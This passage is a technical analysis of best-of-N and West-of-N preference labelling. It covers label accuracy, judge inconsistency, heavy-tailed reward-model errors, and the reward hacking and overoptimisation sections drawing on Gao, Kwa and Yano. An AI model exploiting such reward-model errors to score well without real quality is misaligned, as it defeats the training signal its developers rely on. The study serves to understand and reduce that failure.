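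Duplicates make the effective N smaller than the nominal one. If 64 samples contain only 16 distinct responses, the expected gap is 3.53 instead of 4.69, and accuracy is 97% instead of 99.6%. Aouad and colleagues excluded identical responses when they built their pairs and drew more samples where necessary. Pukdee and colleagues discard a pair if its best and worst responses are the same.

Paraphrases can do more harm than exact copies. Suppose a policy produces 64 responses by wording each of four answers in 16 ways, and the wording affects the labeller's score but not the true reward. The sample contains only four levels of quality but 64 different errors. The highest score will tend to go to a good answer whose wording the labeller overrates, and the lowest to a poor answer whose wording it underrates. Adding paraphrases widens the gap between these scores but not the range of quality.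 The formula would overstate the label's accuracy because the samples are not independent.

### Are scores within a prompt normally distributed?

*BEACON* reports that one public reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt are usually close to normally distributed, with a mean and variance that differ from prompt to prompt. In some cases, most responses scored highly and a few scored very low. Xiao and colleagues also model the scores as normal and plot the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts against fitted normal curves, but they describe real scores as often skewed or clustered.

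Aouad and colleagues looked more closely at four prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, using scores from the large reward model that represented true reward in their experiment. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low-reward side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22 (a normal distribution has 0). The most skewed was for a creative-writing prompt, and the distributions departed most clearly from normal in the tails. This suggests that the worst-of-N response may often be further from the average than the best-of-N response, which a symmetrical model can't capture.

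Reward scores for responses to a mathematics problem can form two clusters. In *Sample, Don't Search*, the scores of 1,024 responses to each of nine school-level problems fitted a mixture of two normal distributions with all three reward models in the study. The paper suggests that Bradley-Terry training causes this by pushing the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. Another possible explanation is that the clusters are right and wrong answers.

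If responses fall into a correct cluster and an incorrect one, N matters mainly because a larger sample is more likely to include both. Suppose the policy gets a problem wrong 5% of the time. A sample of 4 responses has a 19% chance of containing a wrong answer, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance, and a sample of 64 has a 96% chance. If the sample contains a wrong answer, even a mediocre labeller may find a pair that is easy to rank; otherwise the labeller has to rank correct solutions against each other, perhaps on style. Going from 16 samples to 64 could therefore help much more here than you would expect from the Gaussian table.

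A score combines true reward and error, so scores can look normal even when the labeller's errors are not. Under the Gaussian model, selecting for a higher score always raises the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually fell as they selected more strongly for high scores, so either the noise in their experiments violated the model's assumptions or there was some other kind of error. The 99.6% figure at N = 64 is therefore less reliable than the figures for small N, because it depends most on the tails.

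## What if there is no single true ranking of responses?

The Gaussian model gives every response to a prompt one true reward, so the responses always have a correct order. But real responses can tie, and preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. People can also rank the same responses differently, so that no single order matches everyone's ranking.

### Ties and coarse scales

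If two responses have the same true reward, neither can be correctly labelled better than the other. For example, 64 answers to a prompt asking for the capital of France may differ only in punctuation. A labeller that gives continuous scores will still pick a best and a worst, but its choices will depend only on its scoring errors.

On a coarse scale, responses of different quality share a grade. Suppose a judge grades 64 responses from 0 to 5, and ten get a 5 while four get a 1, the lowest grade given. There are 40 possible best-and-worst pairs, and one is chosen at random. The grades still determine which response in the pair is labeled better, because a 5 outranks a 1. That label is random only if all 64 responses have the same grade, in which case the developer can skip the prompt.

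A large N makes such prompts harder to spot. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and the labeller gives 90% of them a 4 but mistakenly gives 5% a 3 and 5% a 5. At N = 4, about 66% of samples contain only one grade. At N = 64, about 93% of samples contain both a 3 and a 5, so the recipe produces a preference label for two responses that are graded two points apart but are equally good.

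In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked the same judge to grade responses on a 5-point scale and to compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, including those that tied on grades but not in the comparison. Conflicts fell to 14.9% when they used a finer scale and averaged the grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This helps when a coarse scale hides a real difference, but if the responses are equal, a finer scale only replaces a visible tie with an arbitrary order.

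### Cycles and the elimination tournament

A labeller that compares pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that leaves no best response. A labeller that scores each response separately can't produce a cycle, because its scores always have an order. Pace and colleagues' selection rule still works when preferences form a cycle, because it picks the pair with the highest confidence, and a cycle still contains such a pair. Their theorem doesn't assume transitive preferences either. However, cycles are a problem for their elimination tournament.

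After the tournament's random first round, a response drops out of the winners' side when it loses and out of the losers' side when it wins. With 64 responses, the one picked as best has won all six of its comparisons, and the one picked as worst has lost all six.

Take the cycle above and add a response D that loses to all the others. Four responses allow three first-round draws.

| First-round draw | Between the winners | Between the losers | Label |
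|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | C beats A | B beats D | C over D |
| A–C and B–D | B beats C | A beats D | B over D |
| A–D and B–C | A beats B | C beats D | A over D |

Each draw produces a different "best" response. All three labels match the preference the labeller would give if it compared the two responses directly, but that isn't guaranteed. If we change one comparison so that D beats A, the draws in the second and third rows both produce the label "B over A", even though the labeller prefers A to B.

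This can happen because the tournament may never have compared the final pair. In a 64-response tournament, any two responses have only a 1 in 63 chance of being paired in the first round, and after that winners and losers are compared separately. One extra comparison of the final pair would reveal the contradiction, and the optional confidence filter in the West-of-N recipe already makes that comparison.

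The tournament can also miss the pair that the theorem is about. In the original example, where D loses to everyone, suppose the labeller's confidence is 0.95 for A over B and 0.7 for every other comparison. A over B is then the highest-confidence pair, but none of the three draws produces it.

Noisy comparisons add to the problem. If the best of 64 responses has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, it has only a 53% chance of winning all six. If the worst response has the same chance of losing each of its comparisons, both are selected only about 28% of the time. Upsets are most likely between responses of similar quality, so the label is often still correct.

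The order in which a judge reads the responses is another source of inconsistency, and it sets a lower limit on the theorem's ε. Suppose a labeller gives whichever response comes first a 0.7 chance of being preferred. The true probabilities for A over B and B over A must add up to 1, so at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.2 or more. In general, if L(A, B) is the estimate with A shown first,

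ε ≥ |L(A, B) + L(B, A) − 1| / 2.

Here ε is at least 0.2, so the published floor is at most 60%. A developer can run this check without human labels. Averaging the estimates from both orders removes the order effect but not the labeller's other errors.

### How consistent are language-model judges?

Cycles are rare as a share of all triples, but many prompts contain at least one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries from eight systems for each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle. But between a third and two-thirds of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. On the document with the most cycles, one judge produced them in 30% of triples, while random verdicts would produce about 25%. A sample of 64 responses contains 41,664 triples, so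 even a 1% rate would mean hundreds of cycles per prompt. Many of these would probably involve only middling responses, which the recipe discards.

How often preferences are non-transitive depends on the judge and on how close the responses are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from sets of three models, showing the judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0% of cases when the models differed clearly in strength and 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% throughout. For long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

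A low rate of intransitive judgments doesn't show that a judge is accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges became more accurate but less transitive when asked to reason before comparing two responses.

Many violations involve near-ties. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They showed every pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. With ties allowed, strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples. In 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. This pattern can be reasonable, because two differences too small to detect can add up to a detectable one. Some cycles in other studies may therefore come from forcing judges to pick a winner in near-ties.

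The same experiment is encouraging for best-and-worst pairs if their responses are actually far apart. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the closest human ratings and 96% in the quarter with the widest rating gaps. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 72% and 90%. On the essays, the two models reached only 84% and 85%, respectively, in the quarter with the widest gaps.

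Responses from a single policy may be closer in quality than any of these texts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges in a setting closer to best-of-N sampling, with six answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash to each of 650 questions. Even the best judges they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, reversing the order of the two answers changed the verdict for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama3-8B. These figures cover all kinds of pairs, so the problem is probably smaller when the highest-scored response is compared with the lowest-scored one.

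### When groups of people disagree

Human judgments vary too. Feng and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier datasets. Their own measure of inconsistency within a pair reached 0.332 for human evaluators on complex tasks. If two random annotators agree on 63% of pairs, with no ties and the same percentage split on every pair, about 76% of annotators support the majority's choice.

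A wider gap in quality reduces random disagreement between annotators, but it can't remove systematic disagreement between groups. Suppose 60% of annotators like short answers and 40% like long ones, and each group follows the Bradley-Terry model with equal strength but in opposite directions. If each group sees a reward margin of 1 between a short answer and a long one, 55% of all annotators will prefer the short one. If the margin is 4, 60% will, and no value of N can raise that further. If everyone shared the same taste, widening the margin from 1 to 4 would raise agreement from 73% to 98%.

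A labeller trained on these annotators' choices may well pick the shortest and longest of 64 responses, the pair the two groups disagree about most. Its label "short over long" is correct by majority preference, but nearly everyone in the smaller group would reject it. The label's meaning is clear only if the developer specifies whose preferences it represents.

With three groups, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose the groups are equal in size and rank three responses as follows:

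- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A scoring labeller has to put the responses in some order, so it can match the majority on at most two of the three pairs. If it ranks them A, B, C, its only mistake is its best-and-worst label, "A over C", which two-thirds of people reject. The other two rankings that match the majority on two pairs also get only the best-and-worst pair wrong. Rankings that match the majority on just one pair get the best-and-worst label right, so in this example a labeller that is more accurate on random pairs is less accurate on best-and-worst pairs.

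*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a similar process explains some of the cycles in language models' own choices. A model may follow one coherent ranking in some samples and another in others, and combining the samples can produce a cycle. Asking a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict therefore reduces random noise but may not produce a consistent ranking.

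### Better does not mean good

If all N responses to a difficult medical question contain dangerous errors, the best of them is still correctly labelled "chosen". The "rejected" response to an easy question may also be good. Bradley-Terry rewards can't distinguish these cases, because only the difference between the two responses' rewards matters.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject all the responses they see. They fix the reward of this "none of these" option at 0, so a response with a positive reward counts as acceptable. The probability that an annotator chooses response i is

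P(choose i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j)),

where R_i is its reward, the sum runs over all the responses shown, and the 1 represents the option to reject them. If two responses have rewards of −1 and −3, an annotator will choose the better one 26% of the time, the worse one 4% of the time and neither 71% of the time. An ordinary comparison would record the better one as preferred 88% of the time and lose the information that most people would accept neither. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but its developers removed those examples before training.

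Rho and Lee tested their idea with simulated choices. A small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with positive text counting as acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts, their reward model approved 104 unacceptable best-of-N responses at N = 1 and 210 at N = 32, although the average true reward also rose. Sampling in two batches of 16 with a stricter threshold cut the number to 63, with only a small loss in average reward. No human annotators took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people apply a stable standard of acceptability.

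A developer could add similar information to best-and-worst pairs by recording whether each response is acceptable. This would distinguish pairs with one acceptable response from pairs with none, but it wouldn't make the order more accurate.

Ordinal labels record how strong a preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses human-labelled datasets with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Its method learns thresholds that divide the reward margin into these levels. For example, if the thresholds around 0 are −0.5 and 0.5, the model gives "about equal" a probability of 24% at a margin of 0.05 and 2% at a margin of 4.

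On 448 test pairs, their main method predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Models with thresholds fitted after training reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The method's advantage in ordinary ranking was less consistent. It had the highest average on RewardBench in three of six combinations of model and dataset.

For best-and-worst pairs, a seven-level scale would let the labeller mark a tie as 0 instead of having to pick a winner. The developer would still need to check the levels against human judgements, because a wide score gap can be mostly labelling error. The levels are also relative, so a +3 can mean that a poor answer beat a terrible one.

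## When does picking extremes select errors?

An average error is easier to work with than a uniform bound, because a developer can estimate it by comparing scores with careful human ratings on a sample of the policy's responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure reward models by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over the policy's responses to a prompt.

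Selecting by score favours responses that the labeller overrates, so the error on the selected response can be far larger than the average error.

### How far selection can multiply the average error

The labeller can select a response only if it is in the sample, and the chance that a sample of N contains a given response is at most N times the chance that the policy writes it in one attempt. The probability that best-of-N selects a given response is therefore at most N times its probability under the policy. It follows that the expected absolute error of the selected response is at most N times the average absolute error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most √N times the root-mean-square error. The same limits apply to worst-of-N.

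Huang and colleagues don't discuss preference labels, but a similar argument covers them. The best and worst responses are two different members of the sample, so their squared errors add up to no more than the sum of all N squared errors. If η is the root-mean-square error, that sum has an expected value of Nη². A label can only be wrong if the errors of the two responses differ by more than the score gap. Markov's inequality then gives, for any minimum score gap g,

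P(the score gap is at least g and the label is wrong) ≤ 2Nη² / g².

With η = 0.1, N = 64 and a minimum gap of 4, at most 8% of prompts can produce a wrong label that passes the cut. With η = 0.5, the formula gives 200%, so the bound is uninformative. Unlike the theorem's floor, this bound gets weaker as N grows, because each extra response adds another chance of a large error.

Rare but large errors come close to these limits. Suppose the labeller overrates 1% of the policy's responses by c, enough for any of them to beat every other response, and scores the rest correctly. The average absolute error is 0.01c. A sample of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one overrated response (1 − 0.99⁶⁴), so the average error of the best-of-64 response is about 0.47c. Selection therefore multiplies the average error by about 47, compared with a limit of 64.

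Normally distributed errors cause much less overrating than the √N limit allows. Under the Gaussian model, a labeller with 72.5% accuracy overrates the response it picks as the best of 64 by about 1.8 times the root-mean-square error on average, while the limit is 8 times.

Huang and colleagues use the √N factor to bound the quality of the best-of-N response. They compare it with the responses of some better policy, such as an ideal selector that always picks from the top 1% of what the original policy writes. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most

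R × C × ln(R/η) / N + √N × η,

where R is the largest possible reward and C is the coverage coefficient. Coverage measures how readily the original policy produces the responses that the better policy would give, and a lower C means better coverage. For the top-1% selector, C is 100.

As N grows, the first part of the sum shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second part grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Ignoring the logarithm, the N that balances them is proportional to η^(−2/3), so reducing the labeller's error to an eighth would justify about four times as many samples. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N loses about √N × η, so the second part isn't just the result of a loose proof.

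### Why a bad pick often leaves the label intact

The label is wrong only if the top-scored response is actually worse than the bottom-scored one, so scoring errors that lower the quality of the best-of-N response may have little effect on the label's accuracy.

Suppose the 1% of responses that the labeller overrates are of ordinary quality, and true rewards are normally distributed. With a perfect labeller, the best-of-64 response is 2.34 standard deviations better than average. With this labeller, it is only about 1.23 standard deviations better, because 47% of the time the labeller picks an overrated response, whose quality is random. But the worst-of-64 response is still the worst of those that aren't overrated, and a random response beats it about 63 times in 64. So fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, even though best-of-N has lost almost half of its benefit.

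The result depends on how good the overrated responses really are. If they are the policy's worst responses, such as fluent answers based on invented sources, every sample that contains one produces a wrong label, and the error rate is 47%.

Labels are also less accurate when the labeller makes large errors in both directions. Suppose it ranks 98% of responses perfectly but, regardless of quality, gives another 1% an extremely high score and the last 1% an extremely low one. When a sample contains both kinds of error, they become the best and worst picks, so the preference label is no better than chance.

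| N | Chance that the sample contains both kinds | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 16 | 2% | 97% |
| 64 | 22% | 88% |
| 256 | 85% | 57% |

On random pairs, this labeller is far more accurate than the Gaussian one, which is right 72.5% of the time. But at N = 64 it is much less accurate than the Gaussian labeller, which the Gaussian model predicts will be right 99.6% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy on random pairs whether a large N will help or hurt. That depends on how often the labeller makes errors large enough to outweigh real differences in quality.

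### Heavy and light tails

For very large N, the result depends on whether the true reward or the error has the heavier tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a score as the sum of true reward and an independent error, then examine how good a response is likely to be if its score exceeds a threshold.

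They prove two opposite results. If the error has a heavy tail, and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true reward of a high-scoring response falls back to the policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit. (Both theorems have further technical conditions.)

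A response can get a very high score because its true reward is high or because the error in its score is large. When errors are light-tailed, huge ones are so rare that a very high score usually requires a high true reward. Heavy-tailed errors make a single huge error the most likely cause, so the response itself may be ordinary.

For example, suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size. A response that scores 10 above average then has an expected true reward only about 0.4 above average. For a response that scores 20 above average, the expected true reward is only about 0.2 above average. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected true rewards would be 5 and 10 above average.

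The following derivation extends these theorems to preference labels, which Kwa and colleagues don't do. As N grows, the highest score passes any threshold, so under heavy-tailed errors the best-of-N response becomes a typical one. If the errors are symmetric, the worst-of-N response becomes typical too. The labeller then orders two typical responses arbitrarily, so the chance of a correct label tends to 50%, whereas under the Gaussian model it tends to 100%.

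Errors may also have a heavy tail on one side only. If the labeller sometimes overrates responses enormously but never underrates them by much, the best-of-N response becomes no better than a typical one, while the worst-of-N response is still bad. If true quality has no lower limit, the preference label tends to be correct even though best-of-N no longer helps find good responses.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed for 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat, but harder to classify for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. A smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave roughly normal scores to random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in the error would normally appear in the score.

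A sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about errors rarer than one in 16,000, but this matters little at N = 64, because an error that rare would appear in at most 0.4% of sets of 64 samples. Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence it found had a probability of around e^(−1340) under Llama, so in practice sampling would never produce it.

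The theory's assumption that errors are independent of response quality is a bigger weakness than its assumption about tail shape, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent. Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't make the best-of-N response worse on average than a single random response, because a better response always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score.

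In an exception to this rule, Huang and colleagues used a small reward model, OASST, to choose among 8,192 answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini to school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than for single answers, so OASST's errors must have favoured wrong answers on at least some problems. A larger reward model, ARMO-RM, raised accuracy by 13.1% on the same problems with the same number of answers.

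### Tail competition on tasks with checkable answers

When answers are either right or wrong, the errors don't have to be independent of quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives correct and incorrect answers separate score distributions. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer exactly when the highest score among the correct answers is higher than the highest among the incorrect ones.

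As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to 100% if the upper tail of the correct answers' scores dominates, and to 0% if the upper tail of the incorrect answers' scores dominates. In the critical case, where neither dominates, it tends to a value in between.

If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The square root keeps growing with m, so for large enough m the spread matters more than the mean. But going from one sampled answer to two raises accuracy exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, which for normal distributions means that correct answers have the higher mean score.

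| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy of best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the answers with the higher mean win in the limit. The critical case requires equal means and equal spreads, so it should be rare.

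The second row is what Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. To estimate when accuracy turns, they find the N at which the two highest scores are about equal:

N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ),

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The result is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means differ by 1, N* is about 7 for a spread difference of 0.5, about 3,000 for 0.25, and about 5 × 10²¹ for 0.1. The formula gives only a rough scale, partly because it ignores how many of the answers are correct.

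Yano and colleagues examined this using real scores from six leading reward models. Their dataset had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model. In summary results for 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, correct answers always had a higher mean score, and incorrect answers had more widely spread scores in 16. Among individual cases, 71% met both conditions for reward hacking.

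Overall best-of-N accuracy rose between N = 32 and N = 8,192 for all four reward models with published accuracy tables. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. On the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, however, accuracy with the same model rose slightly, from 15.7% at N = 32 to 16.2% at N = 256, and then fell to 4.9% at N = 8,192.

Many cases met the conditions while overall accuracy still rose, probably in part because the conditions concern the limit of large N, and N* can be far larger than any realistic sample. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school mathematics problems, the published means and variances give an N* of about 22 for one reward model and about 10¹⁷ for another.

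The other reason is that a wide spread doesn't always mean a long upper tail. For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards the low end in 10 of 12 combinations. Much of their extra spread therefore came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-N can't select. These answers can even help a preference label by making the worst-of-N answer more likely to be wrong. Normal curves also often fit the scores poorly. For one Skywork model, they passed a goodness-of-fit test on 45% of problems for correct answers and 23% for incorrect ones.

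### What tail competition does to a pair

Yano and colleagues analyse only the highest-scored answer. The extension to both ends is a derivation from their normal model.

The lowest of m scores is roughly μ − σ√(2 ln m), so at large N the distribution with the wider spread produces both the highest and the lowest scores. The best-and-worst pair then contains two correct answers or two incorrect ones. If only correctness counts, both answers have the same true reward, and the label incorrectly marks one as better.

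Suppose correct answers have the higher mean, as they usually did in the experiments. If incorrect answers have the wider spread, the worst-of-N answer is nearly always incorrect once N is moderately large, and the best-of-N answer changes from correct to incorrect around N*. If correct answers have the wider spread, the best-of-N answer becomes reliably correct, and the worst-of-N answer changes from incorrect to correct around N*. In both cases, labels are mostly right at first but become ties as N grows, because the two answers end up both incorrect or both correct.

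The next table shows this for a policy that answers correctly half the time. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so N* is about 7. The figures come from numerically integrating the normal model.

| N | Best-of-N answer is correct | Worst-of-N answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 27% |
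| 16 | 61% | 7% |
| 64 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 21% | under 0.1% |

At N = 64, about half the pairs rank a correct answer above an incorrect one, and nearly all the rest contain two incorrect answers. Only about 0.5% rank an incorrect answer above a correct one. An audit that skipped ties, where both answers are correct or both are incorrect, would find that 99% of the remaining labels were right. It would miss that about half the dataset trains the reward model to prefer one incorrect answer to another. A developer who can check the answers can find and discard the pairs with two incorrect answers.

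In this example, best-of-N accuracy peaks near N = 5, close to N*. It then declines slowly and is still 50% at N = 64. So N* is a better guide to where accuracy stops improving than to where the labels become useless.

### Overoptimisation in best-of-N experiments

Overoptimisation means selecting for a higher score until true quality stops improving or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) contains the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on the larger model's preference labels and then used to select the best of n responses.

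Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward of the selected response, relative to the policy's average, with the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of responses from the original policy's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were then tested up to n = 60,000.

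Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward declined less under strong selection. More training data also reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward model was barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores are less reliable.

Best-of-N moves away from the original policy slowly as n increases. The distance d is 1.78 at n = 64, 2.43 at n = 1,000 and 3.16 at n = 60,000. If the true reward peaked at n = 1,000, then by the formula it would be about 93% of its peak at n = 64 and 91% at n = 60,000. It is therefore unsurprising that the West-of-N experiments showed no downturn up to N = 64, and this gives little indication of what would happen at much larger N.

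These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation and measured only the highest-scored response, so they don't directly show how many best-and-worst labels would be wrong.

Aouad and colleagues found in 2026 that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted divergence, equal to d² for best-of-N. Since K grows roughly as ln N, the amount of preference data limits how large N can usefully be. In their theoretical model, only the comparisons relevant to a prompt count, so a large dataset spread over unrelated topics supports a smaller N than its total size suggests.

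Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule, which accepts a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top one. This limits how much likelier selection can make any response, and the limit stays fixed as N grows. With the OASST model and up to 8,192 answers per problem, the best setting of their method raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With ARMO-RM, the gain was 12.4%, about the same as best-of-N's 13.1%.

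Yano and colleagues keep the usual selection rule but stop sampling early if the scores of incorrect answers appear to be more spread out than those of correct answers. With one reward model and a budget of 8,192 answers, this used 32% fewer samples and raised accuracy on the reward-hacking cases from 5.7% to 11.6%. Both methods are designed to return one good response. To make a preference pair, a developer would also need a rule for choosing the rejected response, and a sample size that limits errors in choosing one response may be too large or too small for choosing the other.

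## How accurate have the labels been in experiments?

For a labeller that gets 72.5% of random pairs right, the Gaussian model predicts that 99.6% of best-and-worst labels will be correct at N = 64. The real figure could be far lower if the labeller's errors have heavy tails. The main measurements come from the 2024 West-of-N experiments, which used small models by today's standards.

### The West-of-N experiments

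Pace and colleagues used three preference datasets. The Reddit dataset has 64,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. Anthropic's dialogue dataset has 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and human raters judged about 70% of them for helpfulness and the rest for harmlessness. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. For the summaries and dialogues, the policy and the reward model were both T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters. For UltraFeedback, both were Gemma 2B.

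Pace and colleagues trained the labeller on half of the human comparisons of summaries and dialogues. They then applied the West-of-N recipe to only the prompts from the other half, with N = 64 and temperature 0.7, so that they could compare the gain from these synthetic labels with the gain from the human labels they had held back. Labeller accuracy was 72.5% for summaries, 66.9% for helpfulness and 71.4% for harmlessness.

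Adding the synthetic pairs raised the new reward models' accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to 2.3 percentage points. These gains were similar to or larger than those from adding the held-back human labels, and Pace and colleagues think on-policy sampling probably explains this. They also trained summarisation policies with the different reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries of 1,000 posts. The policy based on best-and-worst pairs did better than the one based on all the human labels.

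Those results measure reward models and policies. To check the labels, Pace and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and asked it to judge the pairs of Reddit summaries. Its agreement with the labels rose with N. At the larger values of N, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than it agreed with human annotators, even on pairs where the annotators were confident. The paper plots these accuracies without giving exact values, so they can't be compared precisely with the predicted 99.6%.

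The selected responses became less typical of the policy as N grew, but label accuracy was still rising at N = 64, the largest sample size in the experiments. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that reward-model errors start to dominate best-of-N selection between N = 64 and N = 256. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, however, overall accuracy rose well beyond N = 256 with some reward models.

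### A model as the judge

GPT-4's rate of agreement with a set of labels can be higher or lower than the labels' true accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, 10 are labelled wrongly and GPT-4 misjudges 10. The labels are 90% accurate, but if the two sets of mistakes are independent, GPT-4 will agree with about 82 of them. It will agree with all 100 if it makes the same mistakes as the labeller, and with 80 if their mistakes never coincide.

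Two models may well make the same mistakes, for example because both overrate long answers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compared two model judges with two of its own authors. Each judge decided which of two answers a student with a given profile would rather receive. The models agreed with each other on 81.4% of comparisons, but each agreed with the authors on only 73.5%. The authors agreed with each other less often than the models did. A shared bias could explain this pattern, but so could the models applying the profile more consistently than people do.

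Reward models trained on labels from PaLM 2, another language model, did especially well when GPT-4 was the judge, and Pace and colleagues mention evaluation bias as a possible reason. They had chosen PaLM 2 for that labelling to avoid training on the preferences of the model that would later evaluate the results.

Another weakness of the comparison with human labels is that the human and synthetic labels are for different pairs of summaries. The best and worst of 64 summaries probably differ more in quality than two summaries in the human dataset. If so, GPT-4 would agree with the synthetic labels more often even if the labeller were no better than the annotators at judging any given pair. The result is good evidence that choosing the best and worst summaries produces easier pairs, but weak evidence that the labeller is more accurate than people.

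### Other ways to choose the pair

In a second experiment on the Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues varied how they built the synthetic pairs. The table gives each reward model's agreement with held-out human choices, first on all test pairs and then on those the annotators were confident about. For the win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and a separate judge compared that pick with a single response from the policy.

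| Synthetic pairs added to the human data | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, confident pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses (ordinary self-training) | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The win rates were judged by a smaller T5 model trained on the human test data, which agreed with human choices on 71.3% of the summary pairs it had not trained on. If each win rate covers 1,000 prompts, its standard error is about 1 point, so the 5.2-point gain for best against worst is very unlikely to be chance, but the 1.8-point gain for best against random could be.

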